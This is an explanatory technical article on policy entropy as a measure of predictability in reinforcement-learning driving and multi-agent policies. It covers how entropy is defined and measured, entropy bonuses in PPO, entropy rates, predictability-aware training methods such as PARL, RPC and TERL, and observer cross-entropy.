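# Policy entropy as a measure of predictability in learned driving and multi-agent policies

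## What policy entropy is and how it is measured

Policy entropy measures how randomly an agent chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, training produces a policy. This is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action the agent might take in each situation. Entropy is close to zero when the policy puts nearly all the probability on one action, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly over all available actions. Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

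Low policy entropy means that the same observation nearly always leads to the same action. People who work on learned drivers often take policy entropy as a measure of predictability, but a low value doesn't by itself show that other road users can anticipate the car. The entropy rate measures how hard the car's whole path is to forecast. Cross-entropy measures how surprised a bystander will be, which also depends on the bystander's own forecast. Exploitability measures how much a rival can gain from the car's regularity.

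### A driving policy and its training

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated cars on street scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Ten times a second, each car receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its own speed and size, the position of its goal, the road within 50 metres, and the positions and speeds of other cars in that radius. The observation contains no history. The policy uses it to compute a probability for each of 91 actions, which combine 7 accelerations with 13 steering angles. The simulator then draws one action according to those probabilities and moves the car.

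The reward is the score that training tries to raise. Here a car gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. At first the cars drove at random and crashed often. After a billion steps of training, they reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 scenes not used in training, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%.

All the cars in a scene, up to 64 of them, run on the same network. This is called self-play, because the agent learns by interacting with copies of itself, which improve as it does. Adversarial training adds agents that are rewarded for causing trouble, in the hope that the policy learns to withstand them. In the strict form, they are rewarded when the other agent fails. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder form, in which half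 the cars in each episode earn a bonus for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours and the other half drive without that bonus.

### The definition, with 91 actions

For a policy π in a situation s, the entropy is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all actions a. The quantity −ln π(a|s) is the surprise of seeing action a: zero for a certain action, large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise, with each action weighted by its own probability. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and with the base-2 logarithm it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

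An entropy H in nats is easier to picture when converted to exp(H), the effective number of actions. This is the number of equally likely actions that would produce the same entropy. A policy that divides its probability evenly over all 91 driving actions has an entropy of ln 91 = 4.51 nats (6.51 bits), so its effective number of actions is 91.

A policy that gives 0.9 to one action and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 90 has an entropy of about 0.78 nats, or 2.2 effective actions. The favoured action contributes 0.09 nats (−0.9 ln 0.9). The others, each with a probability of about 0.0011, together contribute 0.68 nats (0.1 × ln 900), so most of the entropy comes from actions that together make up only a tenth of the car's choices. If the same 0.1 went to a single alternative, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats, but an observer who always bet on the favoured action would be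 right 90% of the time in both cases.

The formula also doesn't account for what the actions are. A driver who is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring steering angles has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and so does a driver who is equally likely to choose full throttle or full braking, although the difference matters to nearby drivers.

In practice, s is whatever the network receives as input, which can include information that nobody else on the road has. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and included in each car's input its own randomly drawn reward weights. These weights make some cars avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. Two such cars in identical positions can behave quite differently even when each has zero entropy.

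Low action entropy is also compatible with a network that has hardly any experience of the situation. The uncertainty that comes from limited experience goes by the name of epistemic uncertainty, and Marvi and colleagues estimate it separately. They run the network five times on the same observation, each time with a random portion of its units switched off (a technique called dropout), which yields five action distributions π₁ to π₅. The part of their estimate that concerns actions is then

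epistemic part = H(average of the πₖ) − average of the H(πₖ)

Suppose all five runs return the 0.9 policy from the example, with the same most likely action. The average entropy and the entropy of the average are both 0.78 nats, so their difference is zero and the randomness is a settled feature of the policy. Suppose instead that each run puts all its probability on a different action. The average entropy is then zero, so the policy looks perfectly predictable if runs are examined only one at a time, but the entropy of the average is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, all of it epistemic.

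### The entropy bonus in training

Entropy is also used in training. All three driving projects use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while to collect a batch of experience. For each action taken, it estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the average expected from that situation. It then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

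A single batch is noisy, so the algorithm discourages large jumps. It computes the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where the clip function holds r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.60. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further. The ratio can still leave the range, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns explicitly that clipping is not a safety guarantee.

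PPO can add the policy's entropy to this objective, multiplied by a weight called the entropy coefficient. Schulman and colleagues say this entropy bonus is meant to ensure sufficient exploration. A policy that has settled on one action stops trying the others, so it never gathers evidence that one of them is better. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the result as a policy that succeeds at its task while acting as randomly as possible. Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out when they compared objectives on simulated robots.

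A small derivation gives a feel for the coefficient. Hold the advantage estimates fixed, ignore the clipping, and look for the policy that maximises average advantage plus c times entropy. The solution is

π(a|s) ∝ exp( A(a) / c )

so the odds between two actions are the exponential of their advantage gap divided by c. Cornelisse and colleagues set c to 0.0001, as do Marvi and colleagues. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), another self-play driving project, uses 0.01. With an advantage gap of 0.001, the smaller coefficient gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the better action, and the larger one gives 1.1 to 1, nearly a coin toss.

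Real training does not reach that solution, and the projects use different rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues also rescale the advantages before each update, which changes the effect of a given coefficient. So a coefficient a hundred times larger is a reason to expect more entropy in the finished policy, but one has to measure how much more.

Too little exploration can also produce a useless policy that is perfectly predictable, such as one that always stays put and so has an entropy of zero. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this happens when cars can continue driving after a crash, with a penalty. A car that drives at random hits road edges far more often than it reaches its goal, so its early value estimates are too pessimistic, and it becomes less likely to accelerate until it stops moving. They suggest setting the entropy coefficient high enough to ensure sufficient exploration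 early in training. *MILER* (2026), a project on driving over unstructured terrain, guards against the same outcome by softening the penalties during the first 2% of training.

### What changes the number but not the driving

If an engineer replaces every action in the action grid with k nearly identical ones and divides its probability equally among them, the car behaves as before, but the entropy rises by ln k. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy, a common correction, does not fix this. The 0.9 policy from the example has 17% of its maximum entropy on 91 actions, but 42% if each action is split into seven, even though the driving is the same.

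Published action grids differ at least this much. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) uses 21 accelerations and 31 steering angles, which gives 651 actions and a maximum entropy of 6.48 nats. Its steering angles run from −0.3 to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees to each side. The 13 angles used by Cornelisse and colleagues run from −π to π, 30 degrees apart. If these ranges are taken at face value, a completely random driver on the 651-action grid has two nats more entropy but steers far more gently.

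Entropy values may not be comparable even when the number of actions is the same. Sisask and colleagues also use 7 × 13 actions, so their maximum entropy is the same 4.51 nats. But they changed the steering angles to 0 and to 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 and 38 degrees on either side, because the default set offered only sharp turns and the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road.

The policy in *MILER* picks one of five levels of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and one of five changes in steering rate, rather than choosing an acceleration or steering angle directly. The two choices are independent, so their entropies add, up to a maximum of 3.22 nats. The simulator integrates these quantities twice before they affect the car's position, so even coarse choices yield smooth motion, and a random choice that lasts a tenth of a second is barely visible. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End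 Driving* (2026) includes some policies that choose jerks and others that output waypoints for a separate controller to follow. One nat of entropy could be the difference between two routes through a junction if the policy outputs waypoints, but it produces only a slight tremor if the policy chooses jerks.

The models in *Comfort by Construction* (2026) have the same training settings and differ only in their action spaces and in whether they enforce limits on acceleration and jerk. The models that enforce these limits can only choose actions within them, so even a uniformly random choice stays within the comfort band.

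Decision frequency has a similar effect. Suppose a car at a crossing goes or waits with equal probability and decides only once. If its policy acts once a second, the entropy over that second is 0.69 nats per decision. If the policy acts ten times a second, the car makes its choice in the first step, and its own speed, which is part of its observation, largely determines the other nine actions. The average then falls to 0.07 nats per decision, even though the car's behaviour looks the same to an observer. Cornelisse and colleagues, Sisask and colleagues and *TerraTransfer++* all use steps of 0.1 seconds, which removes this one obstacle to comparing them.

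The last difficulty lies between the network's output and the action the car takes. Many programs reshape the distribution before drawing from it. A sampling temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so that values of T above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. Other programs keep only the few most probable actions, and greedy execution keeps just one. Applied to the 0.9 policy, these choices give the following:

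| How the program draws the action | Entropy (nats) | Effective actions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 3.97 | 53 |
| Network's own probabilities | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Five most probable actions only | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

Switching a car from sampling to greedy execution, where it always takes the most probable action, changes how it drives. Once it is greedy, however, it drives the same way at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change which action is most probable. An analyst could report its entropy as 3.97, 0.78 or 0.002 nats, depending on which distribution went into the formula, even though the entropy of its actual behaviour is zero. Greedy execution gives zero for any policy with a single most probable action, including one that gives that action a probability of 0.02 and spreads the rest evenly, for an entropy of about 4.5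 nats. An entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule for choosing actions is reported with it.

### Continuous actions

Many robots do without a grid. The policies in the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an adjustable standard deviation σ, and the action is a real number drawn from that curve. The sum in the definition becomes an integral, and the result is the differential entropy. For a Gaussian it is

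h = ½ ln(2πeσ²) ≈ 1.42 + ln σ

The entropy does not depend on the mean action, so a policy that steers hard left has the same entropy as one that steers straight if both have the same spread.

Unlike discrete entropy, this quantity can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement. It is negative when σ is below about 0.24, and a negative number of nats cannot be interpreted as a count of options. A steering policy with a standard deviation of 2 degrees has an entropy of 2.11 nats, while the same policy in radians has σ = 0.035 and an entropy of −1.94 nats. The difference of ln(180/π) = 4.05 nats is due entirely to the choice of unit, yet it is almost as large as the whole entropy range of the 91-action grid. *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables* (Ellerman, 2020) quotes Shannon's remark that the continuous measure is "relative to the coordinate system".

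The value of h depends on the unit used for the action, but its exponential is a width that can be converted between units, here 8.3 degrees or 0.144 radians. Differences in h don't depend on the unit. If a policy's σ halves during training, h falls by 0.69 nats in any unit. The unit doesn't affect the entropy bonus either, because changing it only adds a constant to the objective, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

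Comparing a continuous policy with one on a grid requires choosing a bin width Δ. When the bins are narrow relative to σ, the entropy of the binned action is roughly h − ln Δ. The steering policy has about 2.1 nats with one-degree bins and about 4.4 with bins of a tenth of a degree. The entropy grows without limit as the bins shrink, so any comparison with the 4.51 nats of a uniform grid policy depends on the bin width.

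### Averages over situations

Each entropy value so far describes a policy in a single situation. To give one number for the whole policy, researchers usually average the entropy over the situations that came up during a test, weighted by how often each occurred. Most driving is uneventful, so the average mostly reflects uneventful situations.

Suppose a car spends 95% of its time on empty road, where its entropy is 0.05 nats, and 5% in conflicts with other vehicles, where its entropy is 1.5 nats. Its average entropy is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.12 nats, equivalent to 1.1 equally likely actions. This low average hides the car's randomness in conflicts, where others need to predict what it will do and its entropy is equivalent to 4.5 equally likely actions.

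A car with the opposite pattern can have the same average entropy. If its entropy is 0.13 nats on empty road and zero in conflicts, the average is again 0.12. Most people would rather meet this car, because its choice of action varies only slightly when it is alone and is fully determined by the situation at a junction.

The average also depends on the test route. If the car from the first example drives through a busier district where conflicts take up 20% of its time, its average rises to 0.34 nats, nearly three times as much, with no change to the policy. Adversaries also produce conflicts, so when a policy is compared before and after adversarial training, a higher average measured among adversaries may reflect only the extra conflicts. A cleaner test is to run both policies on the same recorded observations and report entropy during conflicts separately.

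When cars in a multi-agent scene draw their actions independently, as they do in the set-up of Cornelisse and colleagues, their entropies add up. The scene's total entropy therefore grows with the number of cars, even if each car's entropy stays the same. For example, 64 cars at 0.12 nats each give a total of about 7.7 nats per step.

### Motion token entropy in traffic simulation

R1Sim, the traffic simulator presented in *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses entropy computed separately for each situation. It generates traffic much as a language model generates text, using a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens, each representing a short manoeuvre. At every time step, the network takes in the map and the scene so far and gives every token a probability for each vehicle. The simulator then draws one token per vehicle from the resulting distribution. Motion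 token entropy is the Shannon entropy of that distribution, calculated with the same formula as before but with tokens in place of actions.

Policy entropy is low during predictable, inertial manoeuvres, when a vehicle more or less carries on as it was, and high during complex, interactive phases in which several manoeuvres are plausible. In Wang and colleagues' example scene, it rises around the fortieth time step as the interaction develops.

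They compute the entropy over the whole vocabulary, but the simulator draws only from the K most probable tokens, so the figure describes a broader distribution than the one that moves the vehicles. Earlier systems keep K fixed. R1Sim lets it grow with the entropy H:

K = 16 + (80 − 16) / (1 + exp(−H))

The aim is to stay with the obvious manoeuvre on an empty road and to search further down the list on a difficult one. Because H cannot be negative, the fraction never falls below half of 64, so K stays between 48 and 80, a narrower range than the constants suggest.

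To test whether entropy tracks difficulty, Wang and colleagues ranked scenes by how realistically the original model simulated them and compared the best 2% with the worst 2%. The badly simulated scenes had higher entropy. They also benefited from a larger K, while in the well simulated scenes a fixed K of 5 scored slightly higher on realism than a fixed K of 64 (0.9039 against 0.9005). Both results are what one would expect if entropy identifies situations with several plausible options. The adaptive rule improved the overall score only slightly, from 0.7654 with a fixed K of 32 to 0.7670. The reported spread between runs is 0.01 to 0.02, which is larger than this gain if it is in the same units.

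Wang and colleagues treat the entropy as a proxy for both scene difficulty and modelling uncertainty, but a single entropy value cannot distinguish the two. The underlying network learned by imitating recorded drivers, so it may spread its probability because people really do behave in several ways at that kind of merge, or because the recordings contain few merges like it. The five-run comparison of Marvi and colleagues is one way to tell these cases apart. Further training with a reward for safe and realistic motion lowered the entropy in both easy and hard scenes and narrowed the gap between them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced uncertainty in difficult scenes. They may be right, but rewarding some tokens over others tends to concentrate probability anyway, so entropy would fall even if the network were no better informed about the hard scenes.

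## From single actions to whole trajectories

Action entropy describes one decision at a time, but other road users have to deal with a car's trajectory, the sequence of its positions and speeds. A car's trajectory can be predictable even when its actions are random, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose a car is stopped at a red light, and its policy is equally likely to press the brake gently or firmly. The action entropy is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, but the car stays where it is either way, so its next state is certain. Now suppose a car with a greedy policy, whose action entropy is zero, follows a lorry that brakes at random. The car's speed ten seconds ahead is unpredictable because it depends on the lorry.

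One equation covers both cases. Write x for the present state, u for the action and y for the next state. The entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus whatever uncertainty remains about the other once the first is fixed. Either member can come first, so

H(y|x) = H(u|x) + H(y|x,u) − H(u|x,y)

The left side is the uncertainty about the next state. On the right, H(u|x) is the action entropy and H(y|x,u) is the randomness of the environment. The subtracted term, H(u|x,y), is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the next state is known. At the red light, the sum is 0.69 + 0 − 0.69 = 0. Behind the lorry, only H(y|x,u) remains.

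*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that use tools to complete tasks. The entropy of a complete run is the sum, over all steps, of the entropy of each action given the history so far and the entropy of the observation that follows. The action terms alone do not add up to the entropy of the action sequence, because the history in each term includes earlier observations. For example, each action of the car behind the lorry has zero entropy given what the car can see, so the action terms add up to zero, but the sequence would look random to anyone who could not see the lorry. Even the full sum measures uncertainty rather than success, since a low-entropy step can still be wrong.

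### The entropy rate

A longer drive has more total entropy simply because it has more steps. The entropy rate removes this effect by dividing the entropy of the state sequence by its length:

h̄ = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T)

where X_t is the state at step t. The joint entropy equals the entropy of the first state plus, for each later step, the entropy of the new state given all the earlier ones. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one, so the older history drops out and each term becomes H(X_t | X_{t−1}). The first state contributes a fixed amount, which vanishes after division by T.

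What remains is a long-run average of the local entropy

l(x) = −Σ P(x,y) ln P(x,y)

where the sum runs over all next states y and P(x,y) is the probability of moving from x to y. For a car, this probability combines the policy with the environment: P(x,y) = Σ π(u|x) P(x,u,y), summed over actions. If the chain spends a fraction μ(x) of its time in state x, then

h̄ = Σ μ(x) l(x)

In one example, a car is either on open road or stuck behind a slower vehicle. On open road it has only one available action, and at each step it catches up with a slower vehicle with probability 0.1. When stuck, it overtakes with probability 0.5, always successfully, and otherwise waits. In the long run it gets stuck as often as it gets free, so 0.1 × μ(open) = 0.5 × μ(stuck), and it spends five sixths of its time on open road. The local entropy is 0.33 nats on open road, all from traffic, and 0.69 nats when stuck,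 all from the policy. The entropy rate is therefore 5/6 × 0.33 + 1/6 × 0.69 = 0.39 nats per step.

Other overtaking probabilities give the following averages, in nats per step:

| Probability of overtaking when stuck | Action entropy | Entropy due to traffic | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

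The car that always overtakes has no action entropy, while the car that overtakes 5% of the time has the highest of the four. Yet the second car's trajectory is more predictable, because it spends two thirds of its time stuck, where traffic adds no uncertainty. A car can therefore become more predictable by spending more time in such situations, as well as by acting more consistently.

The entropy rate also differs from the stationary entropy, which is the entropy of μ and measures how widely a system spreads its time over its states. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that alternates between two states, A and B, with a tiny chance of staying in A. If that chance is 1%, the system spends about half its time in each state, so its stationary entropy is 0.69 nats. Its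 entropy rate is only 0.03 nats, because someone who knows the current state can almost always predict the next one correctly.

An analyst with no access to the policy can estimate its entropy rate from recordings by measuring how much each extra step of history helps to predict the next step. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for the action sequences of AI agents. In SWE-agent, a set of runs in which agents work on software, the next action has an entropy of 2.16 bits without any history, 1.06 bits given one previous action, 0.80 given two and 0.79 given three. The estimate levels off at about 0.8 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among about 1.7 equally likely actions.

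On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing runs, the estimated conditional entropy rose from 0.74 to 0.79 bits when the history grew from one action to two. True conditional entropy cannot rise with more history, so the estimates must contain errors of at least that size. Successful and failed runs had nearly the same entropy rate, within 0.07 bits at three steps of history.

### Training for predictable trajectories

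Jarne Ornia and colleagues built the entropy rate into training with a method they call Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. It looks for the policy that maximises

expected discounted reward − k · h̄

where k sets the price of unpredictability. The discount gives later rewards less weight.

Standard training algorithms need a reward that depends on the state and the action taken. The local entropy doesn't fit this form, because P(x,y) averages over every action the policy might have taken. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with a surrogate,

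s(x,u) = −Σ P(x,u,y) ln P(x,u,y)

This is H(y|x,u) from the first equation, the uncertainty about the next state once the action is fixed. It depends on the environment and the action but not on the policy.

Their Lemma 1 shows that the policy's average surrogate never exceeds the local entropy, because averaging distributions can only add uncertainty. The two are equal if the policy is deterministic. The same holds for the long-run averages, so the surrogate entropy rate h̄ₛ is at most h̄.

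This is enough to show that minimising the surrogate also minimises the entropy rate. A standard theorem on average rewards guarantees that some deterministic policy π* has the lowest surrogate rate. For any other policy π,

h̄(π*) = h̄ₛ(π*) ≤ h̄ₛ(π) ≤ h̄(π)

The equality holds because π* is deterministic. The first inequality holds because π* minimises the surrogate, and the second follows from the lemma. The result covers only entropy, not the task reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues caution that a stochastic policy that only locally minimises the surrogate need not be a local minimum of the entropy rate.

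This simplification leaves the policy's own randomness out of the surrogate. In a deterministic environment every action has only one possible outcome, so the surrogate is zero for every policy, including one that acts at random and follows a different path each time. Even in a random environment, the surrogate can move in the opposite direction to the entropy rate. In the overtaking example, where the surrogate is the column for traffic, if the car goes from overtaking half the time to always overtaking, its entropy rate falls from 0.39 to 0.30 while the surrogate rises from 0.27 to 0.30. Jarne Ornia and colleagues defend the omission, arguing that it steers agents towards less uncertain surroundings without directly discouraging exploration.

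The transition probabilities are unknown, so the agent also trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. PARL treats the prediction errors as Gaussian and uses the logarithm of the squared error as its entropy estimate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this a strong assumption that may fail where a situation has several distinct outcomes. If the lorry ahead might either brake hard or carry on, for example, the network predicts something in between. Its squared error then grows with the distance between the two outcomes, although the Shannon entropy stays at 0.69 nats if they are equally likely.

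### What PARL agents do

Two small grid tasks have the kind of randomness that the surrogate is designed to detect. In one, a robot can go around or cross a slippery floor, where it has a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. PARL agents consistently went around, while ordinary PPO agents did not learn to avoid the slippery part. In the other task, the robot can switch off moving obstacles, which slightly reduces its reward, and PARL agents learned to do so. The robot's observation includes the obstacles' positions, so PARL's entropy includes their movements.

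The driving tests use the Highway Environment, a simple traffic simulator that rewards a car for keeping to a desired speed and penalises collisions. The baselines are PPO and DQN, an older algorithm that learns a value for each action. DQN earned less reward than PPO in both scenarios. The table gives mean results for PPO and PARL at two values of k.

| Scenario and method | Reward | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
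|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, PPO | 18.9 | 24.4 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway, PARL (k = 0.1) | 21.1 | 28.6 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway, PARL (k = 1) | 20.9 | 29.6 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 29.3 | 32.9 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout, PARL (k = 0.1) | 28.9 | 33.0 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout, PARL (k = 1) | 16.8 | 22.1 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

The entropy rates are averages of the logarithm of the squared prediction error, so they can be negative. A fall of 0.69 means that the typical squared error has halved. The rates are not in nats, because the entropy of a Gaussian changes by half as much as the logarithm of its variance.

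On the highway, PARL cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their episodes lasted longer, which raised the total reward, although the reward per step fell from 0.77 to 0.71 at k = 1. In the roundabout scenario, the roundabout itself is the main source of uncertainty, and with a high k the cars drove through it at a constant high speed to get out as soon as possible. Their reward fell by 42% and their episodes became a third shorter. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give no collision rates with these results, so it is unclear how many of the short episodes ended in a crash. A low entropy rate is not a reliable sign of caution, since it went with slower driving on the highway and faster driving in the roundabout.

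The remaining tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to walk and run. Its physics is deterministic, so PARL would have no effect if the agents' learned models were perfect, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of the paper. The effect comes from the models' errors, which lead the agents to prefer movements that a network can easily learn to predict. PARL therefore reduces something closer to epistemic uncertainty than to randomness in the robot's motion.

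Making movement more predictable often lowered the reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, raising k from zero to 0.5 lowered the entropy rate from 0.80 to −5.00 and roughly halved the reward, from 2,459 to 1,204. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, setting k to 0.1 raised the reward by 8%, but that gain is small compared with the spread in the results.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also ran each trained policy both by sampling its actions, as in training, and by always taking the mean action. This comes close to a direct test of how much action entropy matters for the trajectory. For Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, taking the mean action lowered PPO's entropy rate from 1.19 to 0.74. A PARL policy with k = 0.5 reached −1.90 while still sampling its actions.

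A second comparison includes DDPG, an algorithm whose policies are always deterministic. Its entropy rate was 3.84 on HalfCheetah, compared with −0.02 for a version of PARL with k = 1, and 4.14 on Ant, compared with −0.70. Although DDPG's policy had no action entropy, its motion was the least predictable of all the methods tested in both tasks, at least as measured with the learned models.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding high-entropy behaviour can keep an agent from learning the best way to do its task, and they don't claim that every agent should minimise its entropy rate. They also leave open how the method would work when the agent can't observe the full state, which is the usual condition on a real road.

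### Limiting information instead of entropy

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, obtained a similar style of driving by limiting how much information a policy takes from its observations. Their method, RPC, has an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a compact representation z, and a second network that predicts the next z from the current one and the action. The agent pays for information through an adjusted reward:

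reward + λ · ( log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) )

Here φ is the encoder, m is the predictor and λ is the penalty per bit. If m predicts the new representation well, the two logarithms nearly cancel and the observation takes few bits. The agent can therefore save bits by ignoring detail or by staying in situations with few surprises.

In a simulated driving task, policies with a tighter limit on information overtook fewer cars. When the simulator confined them to one lane, they left a larger gap to the car in front. The policy used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and a heavily compressed policy could avoid using those extra bits by staying more than 30 metres back.

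Compression also made policies less dependent on their sensors. When Eysenbach and colleagues withheld a large share of the observations, RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives. They prove that if a policy uses at most C bits per episode, running it on predictions alone loses at most R_max·√(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return. With positive rewards, this bound is uninformative once C reaches 2, because no policy can lose more than R_max. At 0.3 bits per observation, one of the tighter limits in their experiments, the total exceeds 2 bits within about ten observations. The evidence for robustness is therefore mainly experimental. Eysenbach and colleagues also say that policies with few bits often get less reward on the tasks they trained on.

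A policy can use little information and still have high entropy. For example, a policy that ignores its observations and tosses a coin at every step uses no information, but its trajectory can be highly random. In their MuJoCo tests, Jarne Ornia and colleagues measured an entropy rate of 1.81 on Ant for RPC with a budget of 2 bits, compared with −0.70 for PARL. They call the comparison qualitative because RPC is not designed to minimise the entropy rate.

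A more recent method, TERL, minimises a different quantity, the entropy of the action sequence given the state sequence (You, Wang and Liu, 2025, *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*). A network predicts each action from the previous action and from representations of the states before and after it, and the agent gets a higher reward when the prediction is good. If the representations keep all the relevant detail, this penalty corresponds to H(u|x,y), the subtracted term in the first equation. In the red-light example, TERL would discourage the variation in brake pressure, which had no effect on the trajectory. Because the term is subtracted, reducing it doesn't by itself make the next state more certain.

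TERL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards action entropy. It keeps that reward, so the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, but it adds a penalty when the change of state doesn't reveal which action the agent took. Over 20 training runs on a simulated humanoid walking task, TERL scored 479 on average and SAC 317. TERL's movements were also more regular, and recordings of them compressed to smaller files than those of the other methods. On another walking task, making the penalty a hundred times larger halved the file size, but You and colleagues list no scores at that setting. They expect the approach to hurt performance in tasks such as poker, where a player needs to be unpredictable.

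SAC usually holds action entropy near a fixed target in every situation. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining entropy over the trajectory instead, which would allow a policy to be random in some situations and nearly deterministic in others.

### Maximising entropy

A robot on patrol may need a trajectory that an intruder can't anticipate. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) looks for policies that complete a task while making the path as unpredictable as possible. Temporal logic is a formal language for tasks such as "visit both gates and never enter the yard". The paper maximises the total entropy of the path, which can be unbounded. For example, if a robot can wander for any length of time before it finishes, then for any level of entropy, some policy exceeds it.

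The entropy rate avoids this difficulty because, with a finite number of states, it can't exceed the logarithm of that number. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) looks for the policy with the highest entropy rate among those that complete the task with probability one. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the best policy depends only on the current state and can be found by solving a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

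PARL's surrogate would be no use for making an agent unpredictable, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues note. In the overtaking example, the surrogate is highest, at 0.30 nats per step, when the car always overtakes, but the true entropy rate peaks at 0.40, when the car overtakes about a third of the time. An agent that needs to be unpredictable has to add its own randomness to the environment's.

*Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the idea to agents with noisy sensors and limited memory. The agent aims to collect reward while revealing as little as possible to an outside observer about its path. Noisy sensors cannot raise the maximum entropy the agent can produce, because an agent with perfect sensors can always act as though it saw less.

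## How predictable a policy is to someone watching it

The entropy rate measures how uncertain a trajectory remains to a forecaster who knows the policy. A pedestrian at a crossing doesn't know the policy, so she predicts what the car will do from her experience with other cars. Her prediction can be wrong, so her surprise depends on both the policy and her forecast.

### Entropy plus forecast error

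Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in some situation, and q(a) for the probability that the observer gives to it. If the car takes action a, the observer's surprise is −log q(a). The car takes that action with probability π(a), so her average surprise is

H(π,q) = −Σ π(a) log q(a)

This quantity is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting log π(a) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

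H(π,q) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) + Σ π(a) log( π(a)/q(a) ) = H(π) + KL(π‖q)

The observer's average surprise is the policy entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the error in her forecast. The KL divergence is never negative, because ln x never exceeds x − 1, and it is zero only when her forecast q exactly equals the policy π. Policy entropy is therefore the lowest average surprise that an observer with the same input as the policy can reach.

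Suppose a car yields at a crossing with probability 0.95, but a pedestrian expects it to yield with probability 0.2. The policy's entropy is 0.29 bits, but her average surprise is −0.95 log₂ 0.2 − 0.05 log₂ 0.8 = 2.22 bits, nearly eight times as much. If the car instead yields with probability 0.5 and she knows this, her average surprise is 1 bit, less than half as much as before, even though the policy's entropy is more than three times as high.

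Experience can reduce the forecast error. Suppose the pedestrian's first impression counts as much as ten encounters in which the car yielded twice. She then meets the car twenty times, and it yields nineteen times. She now counts 21 yields in 30 encounters and expects the car to yield with probability 0.7, which lowers her average surprise to 0.58 bits. More encounters can bring it close to 0.29 bits, but not below that. Few people meet the same car twenty times, but what they learn from one car carries over to others that run the same policy.

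Surprise is also a poor guide to danger. If a pedestrian gave the action a car takes a probability of 0.2, her surprise is 2.32 bits whether the car always yields or always goes. Wrongly expecting the car to go wastes a few seconds, but wrongly expecting it to yield may put her in front of a moving car.

### Not knowing which policy is driving

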